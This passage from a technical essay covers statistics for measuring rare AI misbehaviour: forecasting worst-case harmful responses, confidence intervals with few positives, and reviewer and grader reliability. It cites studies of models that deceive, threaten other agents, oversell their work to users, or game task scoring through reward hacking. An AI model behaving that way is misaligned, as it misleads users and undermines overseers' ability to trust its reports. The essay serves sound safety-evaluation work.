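where $1/n$ is the share of prompts with a score of at least $\psi$. They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten riskiest test prompts and extend the line.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 fails once in a million responses, and the worst in 1,000 fails once in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in prompts then multiplies $-\log p$ by two-thirds, where $p$ is the worst prompt's failure rate. The worst prompt in 10,000 should fail 0.2% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

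The team tested this on Claude models with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but some missed by far more, and the average error was a factor of about 50. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

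Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure in up to 500,000 prompts. Their forecasts from 1,000 test prompts were off by an average factor of 20. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which is quick to compute but misses responses that give the same instructions in different words. A smaller test sampled whole responses and searched them for a keyword, and its forecasts for the worst prompt were off by an average factor of 1.5.

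### Amplified failures still need labels

Making failures more common also makes a grader's flags more reliable. In the earlier batch of 1,000 distorted responses, 100 of them failures, the running example's grader would flag 90 failures and 9 non-failures, a precision of 91%. In ordinary traffic with a failure rate of one in a million, its precision would be 0.009%.

Those nine false flags would still ruin the estimate if nobody removed them. Each has a weight of about 1.1, because the original model gives innocent responses slightly more often than the distorted one does, while a real failure has a weight of 0.00001. One false flag would add about 1,100 per million to an estimate that should be 1 per million. People would therefore have to check all 99 flags, which takes about five hours at three minutes each. Reading the whole batch would also find the failures the grader missed, but it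 would take 50 hours.

Reichherzer and colleagues used automatic code tests instead of a language-model grader, but the tests had problems too. One task was to load a file without running malicious code hidden in it. In the direct counts for two targets, all 13 failing solutions used the safe loading function but did not handle the error it raised. The security test counted them as failures, so the measured rate was not a rate of unsafe loading.

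### From a prompt's failure probability to a deployment rate

The deployment rate is the average failure probability over all prompts, weighted by how often users send them:

$$\text{deployment rate} = \sum_c D(c)\,p(c)$$

$D(c)$ is prompt $c$'s share of the traffic, and $p(c)$ is its failure probability. Importance sampling estimates $p(c)$ but not $D(c)$. Averaging $p(c)$ over StrongREJECT requests gives the failure rate for those requests as worded.

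A request's wording can greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more likely to elicit harm. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from 1.3 in 10 million to 28% with the worst rephrasing. They also used some of the rephrased requests to predict the worst risk among the rest, with good results. But they split the rephrasings at random, so most of the rest were probably new wordings of requests they had already measured.

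A few prompts can also account for most of the average failure rate. If nearly every prompt fails once in a million responses but one prompt in 100,000 fails half the time, the deployment rate is about six in a million, and the rare prompts contribute five of those six. A random sample of 1,000 prompts would include none of these rare prompts 99% of the time, however precisely the developer measured the failure rate on each sampled prompt.

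For estimating an average rate, testing more prompts is usually better than sampling more responses to each one. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave 5,694 benchmark prompts to Qwen 2.5 7B. The share of unsafe responses was 7.50% with five responses per prompt and 7.54% with 150. The additional responses increased the number of prompts found to produce an unsafe response from 771 to 1,554, which is useful for repairing the model.

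A developer can make the prompts representative by drawing them from real conversations, as deployment simulation does. Jones and colleagues also assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and they warn that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. Longer conversations are harder because the user's later messages depend on the model's earlier replies. Angell and colleagues suggest simulating the user and multiplying the weights across turns, but they tested only single replies.

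## When too few positives make the intervals wrong

The usual confidence interval formulas assume that the audited sample contains plenty of positives. In the running example, Neyman allocation assigns 463 audits to flagged conversations and 1,537 to unflagged ones. Reviewers will find about four positives among the flagged conversations, and 98% of the time they will find none among the unflagged ones.

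### Why the usual intervals collapse

In a stratified audit, a stratum with no positives adds nothing to the standard error used to calculate a normal-approximation interval. Suppose reviewers find four bad conversations in the flagged sample and none in the unflagged sample. Each of the four represents 21.8 conversations, so the estimate is 87 bad conversations, with a 95% interval from 4 to 170. That interval is calculated as if the classifier were known to have missed no bad conversations.

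The bootstrap has the same problem. It draws many new samples from the audited conversations, with replacement, and uses the spread of their estimates. But if the audit finds no positives among the unflagged conversations, none of the new samples will have any there either. With four flagged cases, the bootstrap interval runs from 22 to 174, and with no cases it runs from zero to zero. Calculating the interval on the log-odds scale, as Chen and colleagues do, keeps the limits between 0 and 100%, but the log-odds of zero are undefined.

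*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested both kinds of interval on simulated benchmarks and found that both had too little coverage. With 100 questions, nominal 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The true accuracies were drawn uniformly from 0 to 100%, so few were close to zero, where these intervals are worst.

Finding a single missed case causes the opposite error. With an equal split of the audits, it raises the estimate from about 90 to 1,080 and the estimated standard error from about 29 to 990. Audits that underestimate the rate therefore also underestimate the uncertainty. *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (2021) reports poor coverage even with 1,000 units, because a sample is least likely to include the values that contribute most to the variance.

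Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest use diagnostics to find days when a few heavily weighted positives dominate the estimate. Experts review those items before the team accepts that the rate has changed. This catches mistaken labels but doesn't help on the many days when the sample contains no such items.

### The fraud experiment

Wu, Nair and colleagues (October 2026) give the clearest measurements of this problem in *Pro-Active Inference*. They developed a form of active inference that chooses one item at a time from everything still unlabeled and can update its model after each label. It spreads half of the selection probability evenly over the remaining items and distributes the other half in proportion to the model's uncertainty. They compared it with four other methods on eight datasets where they knew every true label, so they could check how often each interval contained the true value.

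On seven datasets, all the methods had close to 95% coverage. The eighth was a set of 142,404 credit card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent, a rate of 0.16%. The smallest budget paid for labels on 2.5% of the transactions, or about 3,560. Over 1,000 runs at that budget, the nominal 95% intervals had the following coverage:

| Method | How it selects transactions | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
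| Human labels only | At random | 92.1% |
| Prediction-powered inference | At random | 92.1% |
| Sequential active inference | Guided by the model, in a fixed order | 82.0% |
| Pro-Active Inference | Guided by the model, from all that remain | 64.6% |
| Prediction-powered active testing | Guided by the model, from all that remain | 63.4% |

A random sample of this size contains about 5.6 frauds on average. Under the binomial distribution, a normal interval would then have about 91% coverage, so the small number of positives is enough to explain the 92.1%.

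It doesn't explain why the guided methods did so much worse. The initial model gave 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%, so the guided methods may have had little chance of selecting them. Wu and colleagues suspect that runs that sampled none of these frauds underestimated both the rate and its standard error. The comparison between prediction-powered inference and sequential active inference supports this explanation, because the two used the same model and form of estimator and differed mainly in how they selected transactions.

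The minimum selection probability did not prevent the problem, because it guaranteed each transaction only about a 1.3% chance of selection over the whole run. If all 39 frauds had been at that minimum, about 60% of runs would have included none of them. Wu and colleagues had also added a correction that increases the estimated variance when the budget is small.

The efficiency comparisons exclude the fraud data because a narrow interval is no advantage if it often misses the truth. Pro-Active Inference was more precise than uniform sampling on five of the other seven datasets and less precise on two. Published gains in precision should therefore be reported with coverage, preferably measured at a prevalence similar to that of the intended application. The fraud data had 16 times the prevalence of the running example and nearly twice the labeling budget.

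### Combining exact limits across strata

One remedy is to calculate a Clopper-Pearson upper limit for each stratum and add the limits together. To be 95% confident in the total, the developer uses a 97.5% limit for each of the two strata. Four cases in 463 flagged audits give a limit of 222 bad conversations, and zero cases in 1,537 unflagged audits give a limit of 2,373. The total is about 2,600, compared with 170 from the normal interval.

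Adding the strata's limits is safe but gives a higher total than necessary, because both strata are unlikely to be at their limits at once. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) describes a method by Spertus, Sridhar and Stark that tests the overall average directly. In the running example, an exact test of both strata together would lower the 95% limit to about 1,950. The limit couldn't go much lower, because the unflagged audits alone are consistent with up to about 1,930 missed cases.

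Bayer, Fay and Graubard (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays*, give a formula that also works when every unit has its own weight. Let $c_h$ be the number of conversations that each audit in stratum $h$ represents, $x_h$ the number of cases found there, and $c_{\max}$ the largest weight. Their upper limit adds one imaginary case with that weight:

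$$y^* = \sum_h c_h x_h + c_{\max}, \qquad v^* = \sum_h c_h^2 x_h + c_{\max}^2$$

The upper limit is the 97.5th percentile of a gamma distribution with mean $y^*$ and variance $v^*$. The lower limit is the 2.5th percentile of a gamma distribution whose mean and variance leave out the imaginary case. For four flagged cases and no unflagged ones, the interval runs from 24 to about 2,430. If reviewers find no cases, the upper limit is 3.7 times the largest weight.

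In simulations with a prevalence of 0.5%, two common survey intervals fell below 60% coverage when the weights were very uneven and the cases were concentrated where the weights were highest. The gamma interval kept at least 95% coverage in every scenario, but it was often two or three times as wide when the weights were very uneven. In a real survey of undiagnosed COVID-19 infections, the original analysis put the rate among Hispanic adults at 6.1%, with an interval from 2.4% to 11.5%. The gamma interval's upper limit was 19.6%.

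### Stating a prior for the missed cases

A Bayesian model avoids zero-width intervals because its prior allows for cases that the sample didn't contain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a uniform prior for small benchmarks, which is reasonable when a model's accuracy could be anything. As with smoothing a count of zero, however, the prior largely determines the answer when nobody has found a missed case. The table shows three priors for the rate in unflagged traffic, after 1,537 audits with no cases:

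| Prior | Average number of missed cases | 97.5% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 643 | 2,370 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 322 | 1,620 |
| Centered on ten missed cases, Beta(1, 99,999) | 10 | 36 |

The true number is ten. The last prior gives the right answer only because it was centered there, and the audit barely changed it. Using this prior is equivalent to starting from a uniform prior and auditing 99,998 more unflagged conversations without finding a case. If the grader had missed 900 cases, a quarter of audits would still find none, and this prior would then give an upper limit of 36.

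A developer who uses an informative prior should therefore say where it came from and also report the result under a uniform prior. Earlier human audits of unflagged traffic are a good basis for a prior. The grader's score on a benchmark is a much weaker one, because the benchmark may not contain the kinds of misbehavior the grader misses.

### Bounds that hold at any sample size

Exact binomial limits don't apply when each conversation has its own inclusion probability, because the weighted verdicts can take many different values. Some other bounds require only that the values have a known maximum. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, derived one that uses the sample variance $V$. If the values lie between 0 and $M$, then with probability of at least $1-\delta$ the true mean is below

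$$\bar x + \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7M\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

The last term keeps the bound above zero even if the audit finds no misbehavior. For weighted data, $M$ depends on the largest weight, so one very small inclusion probability can make the bound too loose to be useful.

This guarantee comes with a wide interval. With no cases in 1,537 unflagged audits and $\delta$ at 2.5%, the bound allows about 6,590 missed cases, while the exact binomial limit allows 2,373. The interval stays wider than the normal interval even in large samples. According to *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025), the bound in effect replaces the normal interval's 1.96 with $\sqrt{2\ln(4/\alpha)}$, which is 2.96 for a 95% interval.

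Betting intervals are usually tighter. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, test each candidate rate $m$ by imagining a gambler who bets against it. The gambler starts with one dollar and, before each audit, chooses a stake $\lambda$ on the next value $X_i$ being below $m$. That audit multiplies the gambler's wealth by

$$1 + \lambda\,(m - X_i)$$

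If $m$ is the true rate, the bets are fair and the gambler has at most a 2.5% chance of ever reaching 40 dollars. The interval therefore excludes every rate $m$ for which the gambler reaches 40 dollars.

The largest stake that can't leave the gambler in debt is $1/(1-m)$. With that stake, wealth after $n$ audits with no positives is $(1-m)^{-n}$, which equals 40 when $m$ is the Clopper-Pearson limit. But the gambler would lose everything at the first positive, so practical strategies bet less and give somewhat higher limits.

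Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (*Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, 2026) choose the stakes so that the interval is as narrow as the normal interval in large samples and still valid in small ones. They also give a version for sampling without replacement. Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, 2023) apply betting to audits that use a model's scores to help choose which transactions to check.

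With a suitable betting method, the developer can also check the interval after every audit and stop when it is narrow enough. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines this with grader-guided sampling and a minimum audit probability. On Chatbot Arena votes, the combined method needed about 870 human labels for an interval ten percentage points wide, compared with 1,100 for the best alternative. That width is 1,000 times the prevalence in the running example.

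### Audit floors, pooling and upper limits

A minimum audit probability caps the largest weight, and so caps the upper limit when reviewers find no positives. Under the gamma formula, that upper limit is 3,650 for an equal split, 2,380 for Neyman allocation and 1,840 for a plain random sample, where every audited conversation has a weight of 500. With the same 2,000 audits, no minimum can bring the upper limit below 1,840. The fraud experiment shows that a minimum also doesn't make a normal interval reliable.

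Pooling audits from several periods adds information, which changing the formula can't do. If the developer in the running example repeated the Neyman audit every month for a year, reviewers would find about 50 flagged cases and, 83% of the time, no unflagged ones. The gamma interval for the average month would run from 67 to 271, instead of 24 to 2,430. The developer should pool the counts before calculating the interval, because averaging the twelve monthly upper limits would not lower them. The pooled interval describes the year's average, so it could hide a month in which the rate tripled.

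Pooled periods also provide less information if their errors are correlated. Dobi and colleagues recommend pooling very rare violations by week, and give a formula for the effect of correlation between days. If the correlation were 0.5 between neighboring days and halved with each additional day of separation, seven days would provide about as much information as three independent ones.

After a random audit that finds nothing, the developer should report the rule-of-three limit, here 1,500 per million, and no point estimate. If the audit covers 20 behaviors and finds none of them, each limit must rise to about 3,000 per million to give 95% confidence that all 20 hold at once. After a stratified audit, the lower limit is worth reporting too, because the flagged cases show that the behavior occurs.

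### The approaches side by side

The table compares the main approaches in the running example, where the true count is 100 bad conversations per million. Every approach except the raw count uses 2,000 human labels. Each upper limit is the upper end of a 95% interval for a typical sample.

| Approach | Typical estimate | Standard error | Upper limit | What the result relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
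| Random audit | 0 | 223 | 1,840 | Random selection |
| Raw grader count | 10,089 | 100 | 11,200 | Few false flags for the estimate; 90% sensitivity for the limit |
| Error-rate correction | 100 on average, often negative | 2,560 | 4,700 | The same error rates in the calibration set and the traffic |
| Stratified audit with Neyman allocation | 87 | 91 | 2,430 | Known selection probabilities; for the standard error, only ten missed cases |
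| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0 | 222 | 1,840, from the human labels alone | Random selection and enough positives to fit the weight |

Active inference that samples in proportion to $\sqrt p$ has the same standard error as the stratified audit. The table omits methods that make a model fail more often, because those methods estimate failure rates for chosen prompts, not for a given body of traffic.

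The stratified audit is best for estimating the rate, while the random audit is better for ruling out a high rate. The raw count's standard error is misleadingly small because it leaves out an error of nearly 10,000. The other approaches all assume that the human verdicts are correct.

### A simulation to run before trusting an interval

Researchers usually check an audit design by simulating it on fully labeled data, as Choi and colleagues did with exam answers. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) did the same for patterns in online conversations. One method calibrated a language model's labels and then aggregated them. Its intervals contained the true value in 21% of simulated audits with 250 human labels but only 5% with 8,000, because the additional labels narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

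A developer studying a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 conversations won't have enough complete labels for this, but can plant artificial cases in real traffic data:

1. Take the grader's scores for a full month of traffic and mark a chosen number of conversations as bad. Give some of them the scores of confirmed cases, and place the rest among the low scores as missed cases.
2. Draw 10,000 audits using exactly the planned selection rule, budget and interval formula. If conversations from the same user tend to be alike, mark and select them in groups.
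3. Count how often the interval contains the planted total, and record separately how often it is too low and too high.
4. Repeat with different totals and different shares of missed cases, including a share much worse than the team expects.

An otherwise good interval can be badly wrong if it doesn't group related units. In *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), intervals that treated related video frames as independent covered the true value only 25% to 54% of the time.

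For the running example, the binomial distribution gives the result without a simulation. The total is 100 bad conversations in each row, and the developer uses the same 463 flagged and 1,537 unflagged audits:

| Flagged cases | Missed cases | Coverage of the normal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 92% |
| 50 | 50 | 70% |
| 10 | 90 | 20% |

Even the 92% coverage is partly luck, because the interval ends just above 100 when reviewers find two flagged cases. With 105 bad conversations instead of 100, coverage would fall to 82%. The gamma interval's coverage is about 99% or higher in all three rows because its upper limit is never below about 2,380.

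## Whether human labels can be treated as the truth

Every correction so far assumes that the human label is right. But reviewers make mistakes too, and when misbehavior is rare, even a low false positive rate can greatly inflate the estimate, just as it does with a grader. Suppose a reviewer wrongly flags one in every 1,000 conversations that contain no misbehavior. If they read all one million conversations in the running example, they would report about 1,000 false cases along with the 100 real ones, and the measured rate would be about 11 times the true rate.

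Reading only a sample doesn't help. In a random audit of 2,000 conversations, the reviewer would wrongly label about two as misbehavior, and each would count as 500 cases in the estimate. With Neyman allocation, the reviewer would mislabel at least one of the 1,537 unflagged conversations 79% of the time, and each mistake would add 644 cases to the estimate.

Counting a case only when two reviewers flag it reduces false positives, but much less if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If each reviewer wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will flag the same harmless conversation about once in a million. But if the second reviewer repeats just 10% of the first one's mistakes, 100 false cases per million remain, as many as the real ones. The rule also misses real cases. Two reviewers who each independently catch 90% of them will both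 flag only 81 of the 100, and if three reviewers each independently catch 30% of some subtle kind of lie, a majority vote will catch 22%.

### Why reviewers get it wrong

Whether a second reader helps depends on why the first one erred. Some errors are slips, such as lapses of attention. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), crowdworkers failed 11.6% of test questions that nearly everyone in a pilot had answered the same way. Slips are mostly independent between readers, so a second reader will catch many of them.

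Other errors come from evidence scattered across a long transcript. In one case from *Catching One in Five*, a customer asks for the price of a coffee, asks two questions about caffeine, and then tells the agent to confirm the order. To judge the confirmation, a reader has to compare it with a proposal several turns earlier. Such careful reading is slow. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), people labeled conversations between AI agents that tried to persuade, deceive or threaten one another, and each transcript took 10 to 40 minutes. At 25 minutes each, 2,000 audits would take about 830 hours, compared with 100 hours at three minutes each.

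Reviewers may also lack the evidence they need to label a case correctly. In *LH-Deception* (2025), an automated auditor that saw the whole interaction consistently found more deception than one that saw a single turn. Adding more reviewers who see the same single turn would not supply the missing context. Reviewers who see only a model's replies have the same problem when the definition of misbehavior depends on the model's reasoning.

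The hardest disagreements are about what counts as misbehavior. Deception usually implies intent, and a model that says something false may be mistaken. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI scheming with the attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, and warn against relying on anecdotes and attributing human traits too readily. Zhang used a rubric for overselling that avoids the question of intent. Under it, an agent oversells if a user who read only its prose would get a false picture when the agent had the accurate one in its logs, tool outputs or reasoning. Reviewers can check this more easily than intent, but it also includes cases that aren't lies.

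Even a detailed rubric can be ambiguous. When Smith and colleagues read 48 disagreements between their annotators and their grader, they found 12 clear grader errors and attributed almost all the rest to ambiguity in the rubric. One ambiguous question was whether an agent had offered to change its proposal. The grader counted offers made at any point, while the annotators, working separately, counted only those made before the other agent rejected the proposal. Requiring two annotators to agree would not have resolved the ambiguity, because they had interpreted the question the same way.

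When a definition is in dispute, a developer can ask reviewers to mark close calls, as Zhang's judge does, and report the rate with and without them. If the flagged audits in the running example contained four clear cases and two close calls, the estimate would be 87 per million without the close calls and 131 per million with them.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Researchers usually test human labels by having two people label the same units. Percent agreement is the share of units on which their verdicts match. It can be high by chance, since two reviewers who each condemned a random 1% of conversations would agree 98% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, adjusts for this:

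$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if each reviewer assigned verdicts at random at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The table shows both measures for two reviewers who each have 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate, with independent errors:

| Share of conversations that are bad | Percent agreement | Kappa |
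|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.9% | 0.82 |
| 1% | 99.6% | 0.81 |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.43 |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 0.07 |

The reviewers are equally good in every row, but kappa falls sharply as the prevalence drops toward and then below their false-positive rate. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls this combination of high agreement and low kappa the "Kappa paradox".

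The low kappa is still informative, because for rare behavior kappa is roughly the chance that one reviewer will confirm the other's positive verdict. In the last row, each reviewer marks 1,090 conversations per million as positive, and the other confirms only 82 of them. Kappa depends on how common the behavior is as well as on the reviewers, so a value of 0.82 on a balanced test set can't be assumed to hold for ordinary traffic.

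Kappa also becomes erratic when there are almost no positives. In *AVCORP* (2026), two annotators passed all 200 traces on one criterion, and the grader failed a single trace. Each annotator agreed with the grader on 199 of the 200 traces, but kappa was zero. Between the two annotators it was undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. *AVCORP* also reports an adjusted measure, $2P_o - 1$, which is 0.99 between each annotator and the grader. But that measure would also be close to perfect for two reviewers who never noticed any misbehavior. For a rare behavior, it is more informative to publish how many positive verdicts each reviewer gave and how many of those the other confirmed.

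### How well people agree about AI transcripts

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response about mental health, suicide or emotional reliance was desirable. OpenAI calls this reliability "fair". The percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many responses the clinicians judged undesirable. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.42 to 0.54 if each clinician judged half of the responses undesirable, but 0.09 to 0.28 if each judged a fifth undesirable.

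Several newer studies had people label deception or other agent behavior. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) had two people label whether a model had exploited a flaw in how a task is scored, known as reward hacking, or had stated the hack in words. They did not see the graders' answers. *DECOR* (2026) had two specialists in AI deception label 600 scenarios. *Lies We Can See* (2026) used 48 logs from a game with a hidden impostor, and *DelegationBench* (2026) asked three annotators what an agent should do in 156 situations.

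| Study | What people judged | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Persuasion, threats, refusals and changed proposals | 0.27 |
| *DelegationBench* | Whether the agent should simply act | 0.47 to 0.60 |
| *Lies We Can See* | Deceptive acts in a game | 0.79 |
| *DECOR* | Deception in responses | 0.84 |
| *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* | Reward hacking and its verbalization | 0.85 |

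Annotators seem to agree more when they are specialists or the questions are narrow, although these studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. Averages can also hide low agreement on particular topics or questions. In *DECOR*, kappa fell to 0.55 for responses about education. In the study by Smith and colleagues, pairs of annotators gave the same answer 77% of the time when asked whether the grader had correctly identified false claims, but kappa was 0.01.

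A classifier and a human can agree on most cases and still produce very different rates. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), GPT-5.5 matched a human annotator on 87% of 150 reward hacks. The human called 24% of those 150 deceptive, while GPT-5.5 called 35% of the full set of 491 deceptive. Some studies don't measure human disagreement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) checked its classifiers of real Claude conversations mainly against one person's labels on 50 conversations, so readers can't separate the classifiers' errors from that person's.

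All of these samples contain far more misbehavior or borderline material than ordinary traffic. As with graders, people's false-positive rate is probably much lower on ordinary conversations, perhaps well below 0.1%. But even a rate of 0.01% would double the measured rate in the running example. Showing that a reviewer's rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 verdicts, with no mistakes, on conversations known to contain no misbehavior.

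### Adjudication and planted cases

One advantage of rarity is that positive verdicts are few enough to examine closely. In the Neyman audit, a reviewer who wrongly labels one in 1,000 innocent conversations as misbehavior would report about four real cases and two false ones. A developer can spend hours on those six. If the adjudicators upheld 10% of the false cases, the remaining errors would add 100 per million to the estimate on average. If they upheld 1%, the errors would add only 10 per million.

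*Catching One in Five* used a demanding form of adjudication, in which a second reviewer was told to refute each finding. This process confirmed 85 of 147 suspected issues and explicitly refuted 22, so the initial count was 73% higher than the confirmed one. Adjudicators should also get evidence that the first reader lacked, such as tool logs, or they may repeat the same misreading.

Adjudicating the positives doesn't reveal the cases that reviewers missed. To measure those misses, the developer can plant known bad conversations in the review queue. If reviewers catch 45 of 50, their sensitivity is about 90%, with a 95% interval from 78% to 97%. This estimate applies to real traffic only if the planted cases are as hard to spot as the real ones.

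Planted cases also can't show whether other positive verdicts are right. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserted errors into scientific papers to test automated reviewers and used panels of language models to judge the results. Criticisms of unaltered papers had no known correct answer, and the judges' votes on whether those criticisms were valid correlated at only 0.32 to 0.58.

### Estimating errors without a reference standard

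Latent-class models treat the true label as unknown and infer each judge's error rates from the pattern of verdicts. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known version in 1979. According to *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), their model estimates the prevalence and a table of error rates for each judge, assuming that judges err independently given the true label.

The usual algorithm starts with the majority verdict as a provisional truth. It estimates each reviewer's sensitivity $s_j$ and false-positive rate $f_j$ against that, uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each conversation is bad, and repeats until the numbers settle. At each step, the odds that a conversation is bad are

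$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\ \prod_{\text{condemn}}\frac{s_j}{f_j}\ \prod_{\text{clear}}\frac{1-s_j}{1-f_j}$$

Suppose three reviewers each have 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate. At the running example's prevalence, a conversation that only one of them labels bad has about a 0.1% chance of being bad. The chance is 89% if two of them label it bad, and it is almost certainly bad if all three do.

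In 1980 Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that two tests can be enough if researchers apply both to two populations with different prevalences. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists two further assumptions: each test has the same error rates in both populations, and the tests err independently given the true status. The chance that both tests are positive in population $i$ is then

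$$\Pr(+,+) = s_1 s_2\,\pi_i + f_1 f_2\,(1-\pi_i)$$

Two tests have four possible combinations of results. The shares of cases in each combination add up to 1, so each population gives three independent numbers. Two populations give six, which matches the six unknowns: two prevalences, two sensitivities and two false-positive rates. With three tests, one population is enough.

A developer could treat the grader and a human reviewer as the two tests, and two products as the two populations. But the grader's error rates may differ between products, just as they can between models.

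Dependence between reviewers' errors biases the estimate more. Suppose two reviewers each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless conversations, and 10% of each reviewer's false flags are shared by the other. The Hui-Walter method counts the 100 shared mistakes per million as real misbehavior, then adds more to allow for cases that one or both reviewers missed. It would estimate about 220 bad conversations per million when the true number is 100. If both reviewers always miss a certain kind of lie, their verdicts can't reveal it.

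Such dependence is common among graders. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine language models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. People and graders can also struggle with the same material. In *SciIntBench* (2026), three people and two language models judged responses to requests for research misconduct. Agreement was lowest for covert requests, both among the people and between the people and the models.

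Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that if a panel's errors can depend on one another in any way, its verdicts are compatible with every prevalence from 0% to 100%. Assuming that bad items tend to get more positive verdicts doesn't narrow this range, but outside evidence about error rates does. In the reviewer example, both reviewers flag the same 181 conversations per million. If other data showed that they jointly flag at most 100 innocent conversations per million, at least 81 of the 181 would have to be real misbehavior.

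Medical statisticians are less pessimistic about latent-class models. In simulations, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence between tests led to biased estimates and poor coverage, but was still much better than treating one imperfect test as perfect. That is a good reason to check human labels with a latent-class model. The model shouldn't replace adjudication, though, because at a rate of one in 10,000, a small amount of dependence can affect the estimate more than the real cases do.

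### When reviewers see the grader's verdict

Showing reviewers the grader's flag or reasoning removes much of the independence that these methods need. Schroeder and colleagues measured this effect in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators. People assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations, either unaided or with suggestions from GPT-4. Their majority labels matched 40% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and 81% to 87% with them, depending on how the interface displayed the suggestions.

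The assisted labels also made GPT-4 look better than it was. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.47 against unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The count for one rare theme rose from 4 cases in the unaided labels to 19 in the assisted ones. The suggestions made annotators more confident but not faster. They can also raise agreement between annotators, so a high kappa does not rule out this bias.

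These were crowdworkers doing a subjective task, and experts may resist more. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), reviewers of product advertisements rejected 153 of 187 flags from a pronunciation judge. They accepted 75% of another judge's flags about the product's appearance, although only 46% of that judge's flags matched the judgments of people who had not seen them. Part of the gap may be real, because the ads the reviewers checked probably contained more defects.

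For a rare behavior, even slight anchoring can distort the estimate. If seeing the flag led reviewers to accept 5% of the false flags in the running example, the estimate would rise by 500 per million. Reviewers should therefore record a verdict before seeing the grader's. They can then read the grader's explanation, which may point to evidence they missed, and record a second verdict with a reason for any change.

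A second labeler also needs to work without seeing the earlier label. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) found that showing language models a wrong earlier label prevented 48% of the corrections they would otherwise have made and reversed about 10% of their correct judgments.

### Whether strong graders now label better than people

Some evidence suggests that the grader is already a better reference than a person for certain behaviors. In Smith and colleagues' study, annotators agreed with each other on 68% of yes-or-no questions and with the grader on 75%. If everyone's errors were independent and equally likely on positive and negative cases, those figures would imply that the annotators were right 80% of the time and the grader 92%. When two annotators agreed with each other, they also agreed with the grader 91% of the time, although many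 of those questions showed them the grader's finding and asked whether it was correct. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made one false positive and no known false negatives when detecting reward hacking on unambiguous programming problems.

Those who favor human labels can point to failures that were found only when someone read the transcripts. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* argues that the errors of cheap automated measures do not average out. The deployed judge in *Catching One in Five* missed most of the defects that human review confirmed, but the problem lay mostly in its rubric and the software around it, which makes the result weaker evidence against graders. In 220 conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes describing problems with carts or order confirmations. The rubric had no category for these problems, so the judge filed 113 of the notes under "brand voice",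 and the system that blocked failures never read the scores.

Which people the grader is compared with also matters. Smith and colleagues used crowdworkers and told them they didn't need to be experts. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one grader with a panel of experts and a panel of crowdworkers who had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The grader's scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Both panels were internally consistent, so consistency could not show which panel was measuring the right thing.

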